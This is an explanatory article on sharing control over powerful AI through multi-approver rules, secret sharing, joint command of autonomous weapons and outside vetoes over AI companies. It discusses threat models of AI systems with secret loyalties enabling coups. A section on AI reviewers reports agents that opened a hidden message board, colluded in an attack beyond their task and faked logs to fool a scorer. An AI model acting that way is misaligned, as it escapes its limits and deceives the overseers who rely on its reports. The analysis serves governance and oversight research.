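# Sharing control over powerful AI: multiple approvers, joint projects and chip controls

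## How AI can put decisions in few hands, and what sharing control means

Under shared control of artificial intelligence (AI), no person or body can make certain decisions about a powerful AI system alone. The idea draws on older practices, such as requiring several signatures on a company cheque or a parliament's consent before a war. Proposals for AI differ mainly in who would share control. Some would require several approvers inside the company or agency that runs the system, and others would give outsiders a veto over AI companies' decisions. Under more ambitious proposals, states would jointly own one AI project or jointly control the chips that AI runs on. Critics argue that rival AI projects would check one another better than any joint controller could.

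An AI-conferred decision is one that somebody can make or enforce only because they control a powerful AI system. These proposals try to keep such decisions collective. For example, suppose a president wants to close the parliament. If the president's soldiers would refuse to do it but a force of AI-controlled robots would, closing the parliament is an AI-conferred decision.

### Why seizing power has taken many people

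Rulers need other people to carry out their decisions, and soldiers, civil servants and workers can refuse, stall or leak. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that this is true even for dictators. They build on the point in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to take over a state.

A coup needs some active helpers and a great many people who do nothing. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP), Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups, in which a sitting head of state gradually removes the checks on their own power, for instance by packing the courts with loyalists. His account of military coups draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so plotters succeed by making their success look settled.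 They capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and wait. If nobody objects, people take the silence as evidence that the announcement is true. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way even if the rest preferred the old government, because the rest have no safe way to find out what the others think.

A recent case is South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024. According to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026), a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years in prison for sending troops to the National Assembly and the election commission and organising teams to arrest politicians. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, describes lawmakers breaking through a blockade of armed soldiers and police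 and voting within hours to repeal the measure, which forced the Cabinet to lift it. This supports the general claim, but not the stronger version in which everyone refuses. The commanders obeyed, but Yoon also needed soldiers and police to keep legislators out of the building, and they failed to do so.

The AI company Anthropic makes the same historical argument in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how it wants its model Claude to behave. The document says that illegitimate power grabs have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens, whom it calls the "many hands", and warns that advanced AI could make those people unnecessary. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of these hands and refuse to help with such power grabs, even when Anthropic asks. That would preserve a kind of check, but its strength depends on whoever trains the model.

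### How AI could remove the need

Forethought names three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful systems.

A loyal workforce consists of AI systems that carry out one person's instructions where human staff might have refused. Forethought gives a military example that begins without any plot. During a confrontation with a rival power, officials buy robot soldiers in a hurry, and the head of state presses for robots that obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never make clear which comes first, so in some situations the robots will follow an illegal order. Davidson told AXRP that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of one another, whereas current law might well allow robots programmed simply to follow the president. Such a force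 would also help a ruler who has already taken power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who cements his power by using an automated army and police to suppress uprisings.

AI systems can also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Forethought thinks the person most likely to arrange this is a chief executive who has replaced most employees with obedient AI systems. The executive tells those systems to build the next generation with a hidden loyalty, that generation designs its successors the same way, and eventually systems with the same loyalty are running military equipment. In April 2025 Forethought judged this very difficult to do unnoticed, because it would take a large amount of technical work. Once AI does that work, however, fewer people are in a position to notice. Davidson argued on AXRP that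 secretly loyal systems would be enough for a coup if they made up 10% of the total and the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. This applies Singh's account of coups to AI systems instead of soldiers.

Exclusive access gives a few people AI capabilities in weapons design, hacking, strategy or persuasion that nobody else can match. They could hack the autonomous weapons an army already has, or design new ones and build them in automated factories. Raising a private army today is slow and visible because it takes so many people. Forethought estimated that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as a human brain. Exclusive access also makes the other dangers worse. A head of state could get expert advice on how to introduce loyal AI systems, and an executive could hide the loyalties of AI systems with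 methods that no outside auditor knows.

The premise about cooperation rests on a long record, but the rest of the argument relies on scenarios. Forethought wrote that all three risk factors require AI much more capable than that of early 2025, and that loyal workforces and secret loyalties also require governments or armies to deploy it. Forethought expects real pressure to make military and government systems obey the law. That pressure may not survive a war scare, and a requirement to obey the law may not settle what a system should do when a court and a president disagree about what the law is.

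*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself amount to catastrophe, and that anyone predicting one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. This is a fair demand, and part of the answer is that correction depends on people whose leverage comes from being needed. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* therefore emphasises automation reducing the value of human labour. Hadshar, whose view Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises, thinks a coup may not be necessary. Elections, laws and the threat of strikes could all remain but stop having much effect once large projects no longer need human workers, without any dramatic event for people to resist.

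### Which humans are in control

The common demand in AI policy that humans stay in control leaves open which humans. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They conclude that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so one group can control a situation in which another has lost control. By this definition, a general whose robots obey perfectly is in control, but the people those robots police may not be.

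Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Forethought argues that the risk of a coup exists whether alignment succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, developers can align a system to one person instead of to the public good. If it fails and nobody notices, a leader might stage a coup with systems that later seize power for themselves.

In arms control too, requiring human control doesn't ensure that many people share it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country may benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep humans in charge of their weapons, since fully autonomous systems could pursue military objectives without human compassion. The paper also raises the question of whether military AI can permit the kind of disobedience humans are capable of. But disobedience protects people mainly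 when there are many who might disobey. An otherwise automated army with one human at the top would meet a requirement for "human control" while removing almost everyone who might refuse an order.

"Control" also includes several powers that different people can hold: starting an action, stopping it, and changing the rules for either. South Korea's martial law shows how a check on one power can fail while a check on another works. The Cabinet was supposed to be involved in starting martial law, but in practice it had no real say. Yoon called 11 members to his office, and several later testified that he had informed them of his decision without inviting discussion. Kim reports that the courts also found that he had violated the rights of nine other members, whom he called too late or not at all, and had falsified the proclamation to hide this. The National Assembly had the power to stop martial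 law, and used it successfully after lawmakers got past the troops.

The power to change the rules gets less attention and can undo the other two. Forethought proposes safeguards that include several approvers for military orders and hard-coded off-switches, but concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It also mentions the US Senate's filibuster as a hopeful precedent. The filibuster lets a minority hold up legislation and has survived through custom more than any rule, since a simple majority could abolish it. With AI, someone could change the rules by replacing the approvers, retraining the model, or copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to machines where no approval rule applies.

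### The k-of-n rule

Any of these powers can have several key holders, meaning people or bodies whose approval counts towards a decision. They can give approval by vote, signature or cryptographic key. Under a k-of-n rule, an action needs approval from at least k of the n key holders.

The exact version of shared control comes from cryptography. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, this takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir instead splits a secret number into n pieces so that any k pieces recover it and k−1 pieces reveal nothing about it.

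For a 2-of-3 rule, the method needs only a straight line. If the secret is 7, the line crosses the vertical axis at height 7 and has a random slope, say 3. The three holders receive the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the 7. A holder who has only the 10 can draw a line from that point to every possible secret, and so learns nothing about which one is right. For larger k, Shamir replaces the line with a polynomial of degree k−1, which takes k points to determine. He does the arithmetic modulo a prime number so that every candidate secret remains equally likely.

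Two details carry over to AI. The first is that the rule counts pieces rather than people, so one person can hold several. In one of Shamir's examples, a company requires three pieces to sign a cheque and gives its president three, each vice-president two and every other executive one, so the president can sign alone. Such weighted voting, in which members hold different numbers of votes, can leave one member in sole charge of something that looks shared. The second is that whoever holds the reassembled secret no longer needs the other holders, which is why Shamir's cheque-signing device destroys its copy after use. NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a draft report from the US standards agency, describes techniques that process the pieces separately and still produce the result the whole key would have given.

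Shared control can fail by capture, when one party gains effective control of something formally shared, or by deadlock, when too few key holders agree to act. If k of n holders must approve, capture takes k holders and blocking takes n−k+1, because that leaves only k−1 to approve. The two numbers add up to n+1, so for a fixed group, each extra approval required means that capture takes one more holder and blocking takes one fewer. If every member must approve, any one of them can veto what all the others approve, and Shamir warned that this can paralyse a group.

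Suppose five independent key holders each have a 10% chance of being corrupted, meaning that they will approve whatever one particular party wants. Under a 3-of-5 rule, that party needs at least three of them. The chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. Four adds 0.045% and five adds 0.001%, for a total of about 0.9%. If each holder instead has a 10% chance of refusing an action that ought to go ahead, the chance of deadlock is also about 0.9%, because blocking takes three refusals. Under a 5-of-5 rule, the party needs all five holders, so its chance falls to 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. But a single refusal blocks the action, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

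| Rule | Holders needed to capture | Chance of capture | Holders needed to block | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 41% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 8.1% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.9% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 0.05% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 41% |

A 3-of-5 rule is about twelve times better than a lone decision-maker on both counts. A 1-of-5 rule is four times worse than a lone decision-maker on capture, because an attacker needs to capture only one of five people. NIST similarly notes that splitting a cryptographic key gives attackers more places to attack, and that a higher threshold does not directly mean higher security.

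The 10% is an illustration, and the results are sensitive to it. If each holder has a 30% chance of being corrupted, the chance of capture under 3-of-5 is about 16%, and at 50% the majority rule is no safer than a single holder. The holders' independence matters at least as much. If someone can bribe or dismiss all five at once, the chance of capture rises back towards that of a single holder.

The best k probably depends on the decision. For sending armed robots into a capital city, capture is much worse than delay, which favours a high k. For switching them off, a low k looks better, although if k is 1, a wartime enemy could disarm the country by corrupting any one of the five holders. Changing the rules should take at least as many approvals as the strictest rule that can be changed. Otherwise, three of the five holders could amend a 5-of-5 rule and then act without the other two.

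In the coups that Singh describes, people who keep quiet help the plotters, but under a formal k-of-n approval rule, a holder who keeps quiet withholds approval. If one of ten holders is loyal to a plotter and the other nine do nothing, the plotter cannot get approval unless the rule requires only one. This seems a good reason to build approvals into the system instead of counting on people to resist afterwards. However, holders who do nothing also block action needed in a real emergency.

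Any scheme for sharing control should be judged by how many people must agree and whom they represent. If five officers owe their posts to one president, a rule that all five must approve may still let the president decide alone. Five approvers who answer to rival parties or states would be much harder for any one person or group to control, and quite a bit more likely to refuse.

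## The case for several approvers inside the organisation that runs the AI

The quickest place to start sharing control is inside the organisation that runs the AI system. An AI company can change its own software so that no employee can copy model weights alone, and a defence ministry can change its own procedures to require a second officer's approval. Neither has to negotiate a treaty first. Security engineers call this multi-party authorization, in which the system blocks an action until someone other than the requester approves it. Large technology companies already protect their most important systems this way.

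Many outside controls depend on inside ones. If one engineer can copy the weights to a private machine, a parliament's veto over the model's deployment does little, because the engineer can run the model there without permission. An approval rule built into the system also stops an action beforehand, whereas outsiders would often learn of it too late.

Company rules can also become law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes companies' safety frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Forethought notes that laws are harder to establish and remove than internal policies. That favours adopting internal rules now and turning them into law before anybody has a strong reason to repeal them.

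### Which decisions need a second person

Copying a model's weights is the obvious candidate for requiring several approvers. A May 2025 security report by Anthropic explains that a thief could run a stolen model on outside machines, where the company's monitoring and safeguards would not apply.

Changing a model's instructions or training goals is harder to notice, and it is how an insider would create a secret loyalty. Forethought proposes having separate teams of people run different stages of development, even after AI can do all the work, and having several people review all the code. It also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the weights as soon as training ends. The fingerprint is a short number computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them, so people can check for tampering if they keep copies of the number in several places. It wouldn't reveal a loyalty added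 during training, so the code review matters more.

Researchers have good reasons to want access to a model without its usual safeguards, such as testing whether it could help somebody build a weapon. Auditors may need to create models with hidden loyalties to practise finding them. Forethought admits that such work is hard to tell apart from misuse, and offers two solutions. The company could allow the work by default, log it, and later compare the logs with each person's official duties. Or it could train its models not to help until several people have signed off, with more signatures required for projects that use more compute.

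The compute rule has a gap because fine-tuning, a further round of training on a finished model, can probably remove safeguards quite easily, as Anthropic acknowledges. Technical staff fine-tune models all the time, so requiring three signatures for every run would greatly slow ordinary research, but exempting small runs may exempt dangerous ones too. The best available compromise seems to be logging every run and requiring signatures only for some.

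### Following one request through the system

A researcher might want to use a model without its refusals for two weeks to test its knowledge of biological weapons. Under Anthropic's two-party control, anyone who needs access to model weights must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

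Forethought's proposals suggest a fuller version. The researcher files a request that states the model, purpose, amount of compute and end date. A colleague from another team and a security officer each read it separately and sign it cryptographically, so that changing a word would invalidate both signatures. Because the project uses a lot of compute, the audit team must also sign. The software checks the three signatures, then lets the researcher send questions to the model on the company's own machines without ever receiving the weights. Access ends after two weeks.

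Each step goes into a log, and each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so deleting an entry would break the chain. Outside auditors hold copies of the latest fingerprint and can read the entries. Forethought would also give sensitive information of this kind to legislators from all major parties and publish a redacted version.

The weak point is whoever maintains the approval software. Its log records only the requests that pass through it, so an administrator who bypasses the software leaves no entry. This is a practical problem. In 2025 Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as work it still had to do. Changing the approval software amounts to changing the rules, so it should require at least as many approvals as the most sensitive request.

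### What Anthropic's rules require

Anthropic publishes its rules in unusual detail, though they are evidence about only one company. In October 2024 it announced a non-binding plan to replace employees' standing access to model weights with multi-party authorization. By May 2025 a two-party version was running.

The second signature mainly protects against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. That same month, Anthropic amended its policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" and insiders working for a state from the threats that its security standard had to withstand. Previously, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Under the amended policy, insiders counted as sophisticated if they had access to systems that process the weights or could request it. The second signature applies to these people too, but Anthropic did not commit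 to being secure against them.

Deployment decisions follow a different procedure. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. This is probably weaker than a true 2-of-2 rule, because the officer is a member of staff whom the chief executive can presumably replace. The board and an outside trust normally hear about the decision afterwards, but both must approve it if it rests largely on the argument that rivals' models make the danger unavoidable.

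Some decisions could go ahead with only one person's approval. Under a goal listed in *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of retired or revised safety targets, the Responsible Scaling Officer could, and usually would, let the company use a new model internally for a time before its alignment audit was finished. The audit and a second approval had to follow within a reasonable time. Anthropic retired that goal in October 2026. The exception matters because a model used inside the company may already be helping to build its successor.

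Anthropic describes controls that would bind its own chief executive, but it recommends them for the whole industry once AI can automate research, and it says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own. Its own plans rely more on monitoring. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which could reveal that someone had secretly swapped the model. This kind of monitoring doesn't stop anything by itself, but it can deter people who expect somebody to act on what it finds.

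*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, counts the internal veto points among the commitments that matter most, but argues that everything ultimately depends on trust because the company can change the policy at any time. That is right about the company but slightly overstates the power of any individual in it, because the board has to approve changes that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose.

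### Sharing command of autonomous weapons

Forethought offers two ways to stop one person from commanding enough autonomous weapons for a coup. The first keeps the ordinary chain of command. Each junior officer controls a small group of machines, so a general can use a large force only through those officers. In the second, a large force acts as one, but its orders take effect only after several people approve them. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

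The first option involves more people, but its safety depends on how many of them a plotter needs. Forethought observes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. Suppose an army has 10,000 armed drones, divided among 200 officers with 50 each, and that 500 drones are enough to seize the capital. A plotter then needs any ten of the 200 officers. If each officer independently has a 10% chance of being willing, there is a more than 99% chance that at least ten are. A committee that needs three of its five members to approve would back the plot only about 0.9% of the time if each member had the same independent 10% chance of being willing.

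Under the first option, the other 190 officers protect the country because they also have drones. But as Singh's account of coups suggests, they may wait to see who is winning. An army could combine the two options by leaving the drones under many officers and requiring a committee's approval before any large group of drones moves or loads its weapons.

More speculatively, Forethought suggests a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with domestic insurrections. It also wants armies to buy from several suppliers that rely on different AI projects, so that no single project could subvert the whole force.

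Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* applies some of these ideas to the United States. It proposes multi-party authorization, a limit on the autonomous force that any one human can command, and software that confines weapons to particular areas. At the time of writing, only a Defense Department directive governed American autonomous weapons, and the government could rescind it at any time. Forethought therefore recommends putting rules into the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass anyway. It also wants the government to log its use of AI, treat the logs as federal records, and have software report suspicious AI behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. AI companies can't do this monitoring well, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

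Such rules could slow an army that adopts them, and Forethought accepts that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. That is a reason to require the approvals for deployment and changes of mission, where a delay of minutes matters less than it does in battle.

### Refusal by the AI itself

An AI system trained to refuse illegal orders would add a check that doesn't depend on a committee. Forethought notes that some South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 crisis, and thinks they probably prevented something worse. Other commanders obeyed. Soldiers decide separately, so one unit can refuse an illegal order while another carries it out. Ten thousand robots running the same model will probably all refuse or all comply, so their refusal resembles a single veto that a plotter has to defeat only once.

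Somebody also has to decide what the law means, and Forethought sees a danger in each of three options. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, that author gains hidden power. If it defers completely to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. Courts don't have that power today, because an army would be unlikely to obey judges who baselessly claimed to run the whole government. If the AI interprets the text itself, it may act on a loophole nobody foresaw. Forethought's most confident recommendation is to test models on an enormous number of strange and controversial cases before anyone relies on them.

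The developer can remove the refusal by retraining the model, and so can anyone who has the weights and knows how to fine-tune. A government can also look for another supplier. Forethought argues that governments cannot unilaterally rewrite the terms on which they buy AI, which would make contracts a real constraint. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 casts doubt on that argument. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), talks broke down over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's AI in classified work. The government then labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and other leading AI companies struck new deals.

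Anthropic still kept some bargaining power. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) describes the White House discussing use of the company's newest model while still trying to blacklist the company. A supplier's terms seem to hold for about as long as the customer has no equally good alternative.

### Project Glasswing shared access, not control

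That model was Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding flaws in software. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic feared it could make large cyberattacks more likely, and on 7 April gave it to a group of technology and security firms so they could strengthen their defences first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

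This does reduce the danger of exclusive access. Forethought had recommended a year earlier that developers share powerful hacking capabilities first with those who secure critical systems. A plotter inside an AI company would find it harder to break into a bank or cloud provider that had already used the same model to repair its software.

But Anthropic chose the partners and set the security requirements they had to meet. It consulted them, the security industry and the US government before expanding the project, but there is no sign that the partners have a vote on who joins next, how Anthropic retrains the model or what Anthropic does with it internally. The partners use the model through Anthropic's service or cloud platforms, so Anthropic can presumably cut them off. As far as the published terms show, none of the roughly 200 organisations with access has a veto.

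The US government exercised a veto over access when it issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The most useful test for any arrangement for sharing control is probably whether a participant could stop something the owner wants to do. Being able to use the model is valuable, but it doesn't give a participant that power.

### Can AI reviewers count as approvers?

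As AI systems do more of the work, human approvers will struggle to read what they are approving. In May 2025 Anthropic was already using its model Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. The next step would be to let an AI reviewer's approval count as one of the k required approvals. That makes sense only if the reviewers are independent of one another and of the system they review.

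An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives reason for doubt. The research group METR investigated it, partly on OpenAI's premises, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a hacking test, each meant to be isolated from the others. Some were accidentally given impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents noticed that all the agents fetched software from the same internal store, and that they could leave messages there by creating folders. Roughly 1,200 agents found this message board and posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

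METR looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. Over 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent declined because it judged the attack malicious.

The 90% is not an estimate of how often AI reviewers would collude, because reviewers would have different instructions, and these agents were a minority who had found the board, often while sharing the same frustrated goal. But the incident does undermine the assumption that running agents in separate compartments makes them independent. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, agents had also successfully faked parts of the log, so that it showed one command while another ran. The fakes that METR found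 were small tests, aimed at an automated scorer. METR could not rule out larger ones that it had missed, partly because there was so much material that it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it said were often unreliable.

Copies of one model share its flaws even if they never communicate. Suppose five AI reviewers replace the key holders in the earlier 3-of-5 example, where independent errors let a wrong action through about 0.9% of the time. If half of each reviewer's 10% risk comes from a flaw they all have, such as a secret loyalty from training, that flaw alone creates a 5% chance that all five approve a wrong action. The total chance of a wrong approval is then about 5.1%, six times the original figure. Requiring all five approvals, or adding 50 more copies, would still leave a risk of about 5%.

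Models from different developers that cannot exchange messages would probably do better. A more cautious rule is to let AI reviewers block a request or send it back to a person, but not approve it in a person's place. An extra veto cannot make capture easier. It can only cause delay, which people can end if they can overrule the AI with additional signatures.

### Approvers who share an employer

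The main objection to these internal arrangements is that an organisation can dismiss its own approvers. If a security officer won't sign, the chief executive can appoint one who will. Automation makes this worse, because threatening to resign is less effective once AI can do the job. Forethought wants employees to keep their influence over AI development even when the company could replace them, but the company's leaders would then have little commercial reason to allow it.

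Defenders can reply that dismissing people takes time and attracts attention. If an executive has to fire two security officers before copying the weights, two people who no longer depend on the company for a salary will know what the executive wanted, whereas an executive who can copy the weights alone may leave no witnesses. Anthropic's policy gives such people some protection. Staff can report violations anonymously, and a board member is among those who receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees raising safety concerns, and at least 200 employees see its full risk reports.

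Forethought adds that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act if given an easy chance but wouldn't spend months dismantling safeguards to create one. Other powerful people inside the organisation would also lose out if shared approvals were removed, and could resist the change together. This reasoning is persuasive when the threat is a rogue engineer or an executive tempted by a sudden opportunity, but much less so when it is a determined head of state or founder who has already filled the organisation with allies.

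Better rules for replacing approvers would help somewhat. For example, the rules could stop a replacement's signature from counting for the first 60 days and require the organisation to notify outside auditors of every dismissal. A plotter would then have to start early, and people who could object would know about the dismissals. But anyone who can rewrite the organisation's rules can also abolish the waiting period, unless at least one approver works for somebody else.

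## The case for outside vetoes over AI companies

The basic argument for letting outsiders veto an AI company's decisions is that a chief executive can replace a security officer who refuses to sign off, but cannot so easily replace someone another institution appoints. At OpenAI, the outsider is a charity that controls the company, and at Anthropic it is a trust that elects most of the board.

Outsiders may also weigh a risk differently. A company that delays a model can lose customers to its rivals, which costs its managers and investors money. Someone with no shares or salary at stake can give more weight to the interests of everyone else. The usual objections are that outsiders know less than managers, that nobody elected them, and that they will back down when a veto is most needed.

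A veto can lose most of its value if its holder backs down. Suppose a company's managers have a 10% chance of approving a dangerous release. An outsider who blocks nine out of ten of the dangerous releases they approve cuts the risk to 1%. If the outsider objects just as often but backs down eight times out of nine, the risk falls only to 9%. A company's charter is a poor guide to whether the people it allows to object will keep objecting under pressure.

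### From ethics advice to a binding veto

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that ethics reviews and impact assessments fail because they identify risks without giving anyone the authority to act on them. Their subject is the military use of AI research, but much of the argument applies to AI companies. Researchers, universities, funders and buyers share responsibility, so each can blame the others. An organisation that holds back loses ground to its competitors. Organisations can also write a review instead of changing anything.

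Sahoo and colleagues propose a binding veto over the transfer and deployment of research, but not over the research itself. Thresholds set in advance, such as credible signs that an army is adopting the work, would trigger the veto. A committee that includes people from the communities likely to be harmed would decide, with a right of appeal and protection from retaliation. Sahoo and colleagues also think automatic consequences work better than discretionary ones. That seems right for AI companies too, since a company can lobby whoever has discretion over a penalty.

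An appendix puts rough numbers on the argument. If n people share responsibility, each carries 1/n of it, and they act together only if the other n−1 all coordinate, each with probability α. The enforceable part of responsibility is then αⁿ⁻¹/n, or about 13% for six people with α = 0.95. A second calculation lets each organisation choose its own level of restraint between 0 and 1, and with the default values they all settle at 0.15. Multiplying the two figures gives an estimate that even a complete set of ethics documents prevents only about 2% of the harm.

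A veto does far better in this model, mainly because Sahoo and colleagues set enforceability to 100% whenever a veto exists, and restraint to whatever level the veto demands. So the model is a guide to what a veto could achieve if nobody could get round it. They accept that hostile actors might capture a veto body, and call for research on real veto decisions. OpenAI's directors had already made a decision close to a veto.

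### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit's board controlled OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman returned four days later, after which most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

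The directors removed a person instead of stopping an action, so this wasn't a veto in the strict sense. The dispute probably wasn't about safety either. Accounts still differ, but an independent review concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal.

Still, it is the best available evidence on how outside control of an AI company holds up. After dismissing Altman, the directors needed employees to keep working and investors to keep funding the company, and they had no way to make either group do so. Their legal right to dismiss him doesn't seem to have been the problem.

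Staff resistance can favour the person in charge, which complicates the idea that needing many people's cooperation protects against concentrated power. South Korean lawmakers defeated a president by refusing to accept martial law, whereas OpenAI's employees restored a chief executive when they refused to accept the board's decision. Whether the OpenAI outcome was good depends on whether the board was right.

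The complaint about candour raises a separate difficulty, because outside directors learn about a company largely from the people they oversee. A chief executive who controls what they hear may never face their veto.

### What OpenAI agreed with two states

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its commercial side as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls this company and owns 26% of it. OpenAI signed a memorandum accepting the conditions California's attorney general had set for not opposing the change. Delaware's attorney general completed a separate review in the same week.

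Under the California memorandum, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Its Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers this arrangement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants.

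The power over directors resembles what the board had in 2023. The power to halt a release looks more useful, because the committee can stop one model without dismissing anyone. The agreement also involves a state government, which depends much less on the goodwill of OpenAI's staff and investors. If Altman released a model that the committee had halted, California could presumably take OpenAI to court.

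However, the release goes ahead unless the committee stops it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A committee that is undecided, badly informed or reluctant to cause conflict therefore lets the release through. If OpenAI needed the committee's approval for every major release, the committee would block a release by failing to act.

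The committee is also less independent than its powers suggest. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, so they might have to halt a product they had supported there. Aprill worries about the lure of profit, too. The Foundation's 26% stake adds to that lure, because a delay that costs OpenAI money also leaves the Foundation less to spend on charity.

OpenAI has partly addressed the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became a Foundation director in September 2026 and attends commercial board meetings as a non-voting observer. He can hear what the commercial directors hear without voting for plans he may later have to judge. This helps with the information problem, but less if managers settle the important questions before the meeting.

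It is unclear whether the committee has ever halted a release. Aprill points out that companies don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves. Outsiders would have trouble telling a committee that quietly won a month's delay from one that had never objected.

### Anthropic separates money from votes

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it created its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees held special shares that let them elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Anthropic designed the trust to keep its trustees free of any financial interest in the company.

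The trust kept its special position when Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in October, sets out five classes of shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains several of the details.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
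|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
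| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

General votes cover almost all shareholder decisions, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders decide who fills the other three seats through their Class F share.

The Class F share works much like a k-of-n rule. While all seven co-founders remain, any four of them can direct its 50.1% of the votes. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so Class A holders decide. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three co-founders for 90 days. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) specifies that the majority is counted among the remaining co-founders, so if only three were left, two could decide every general vote.

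The trust already had its four seats before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the LessWrong user loops, describes the rules as of 7 October, when common shareholders elected two of the other directors and investors with preferred shares elected one. Under the new structure, the founders' share controls all three of those seats, so outside investors lost the one they had.

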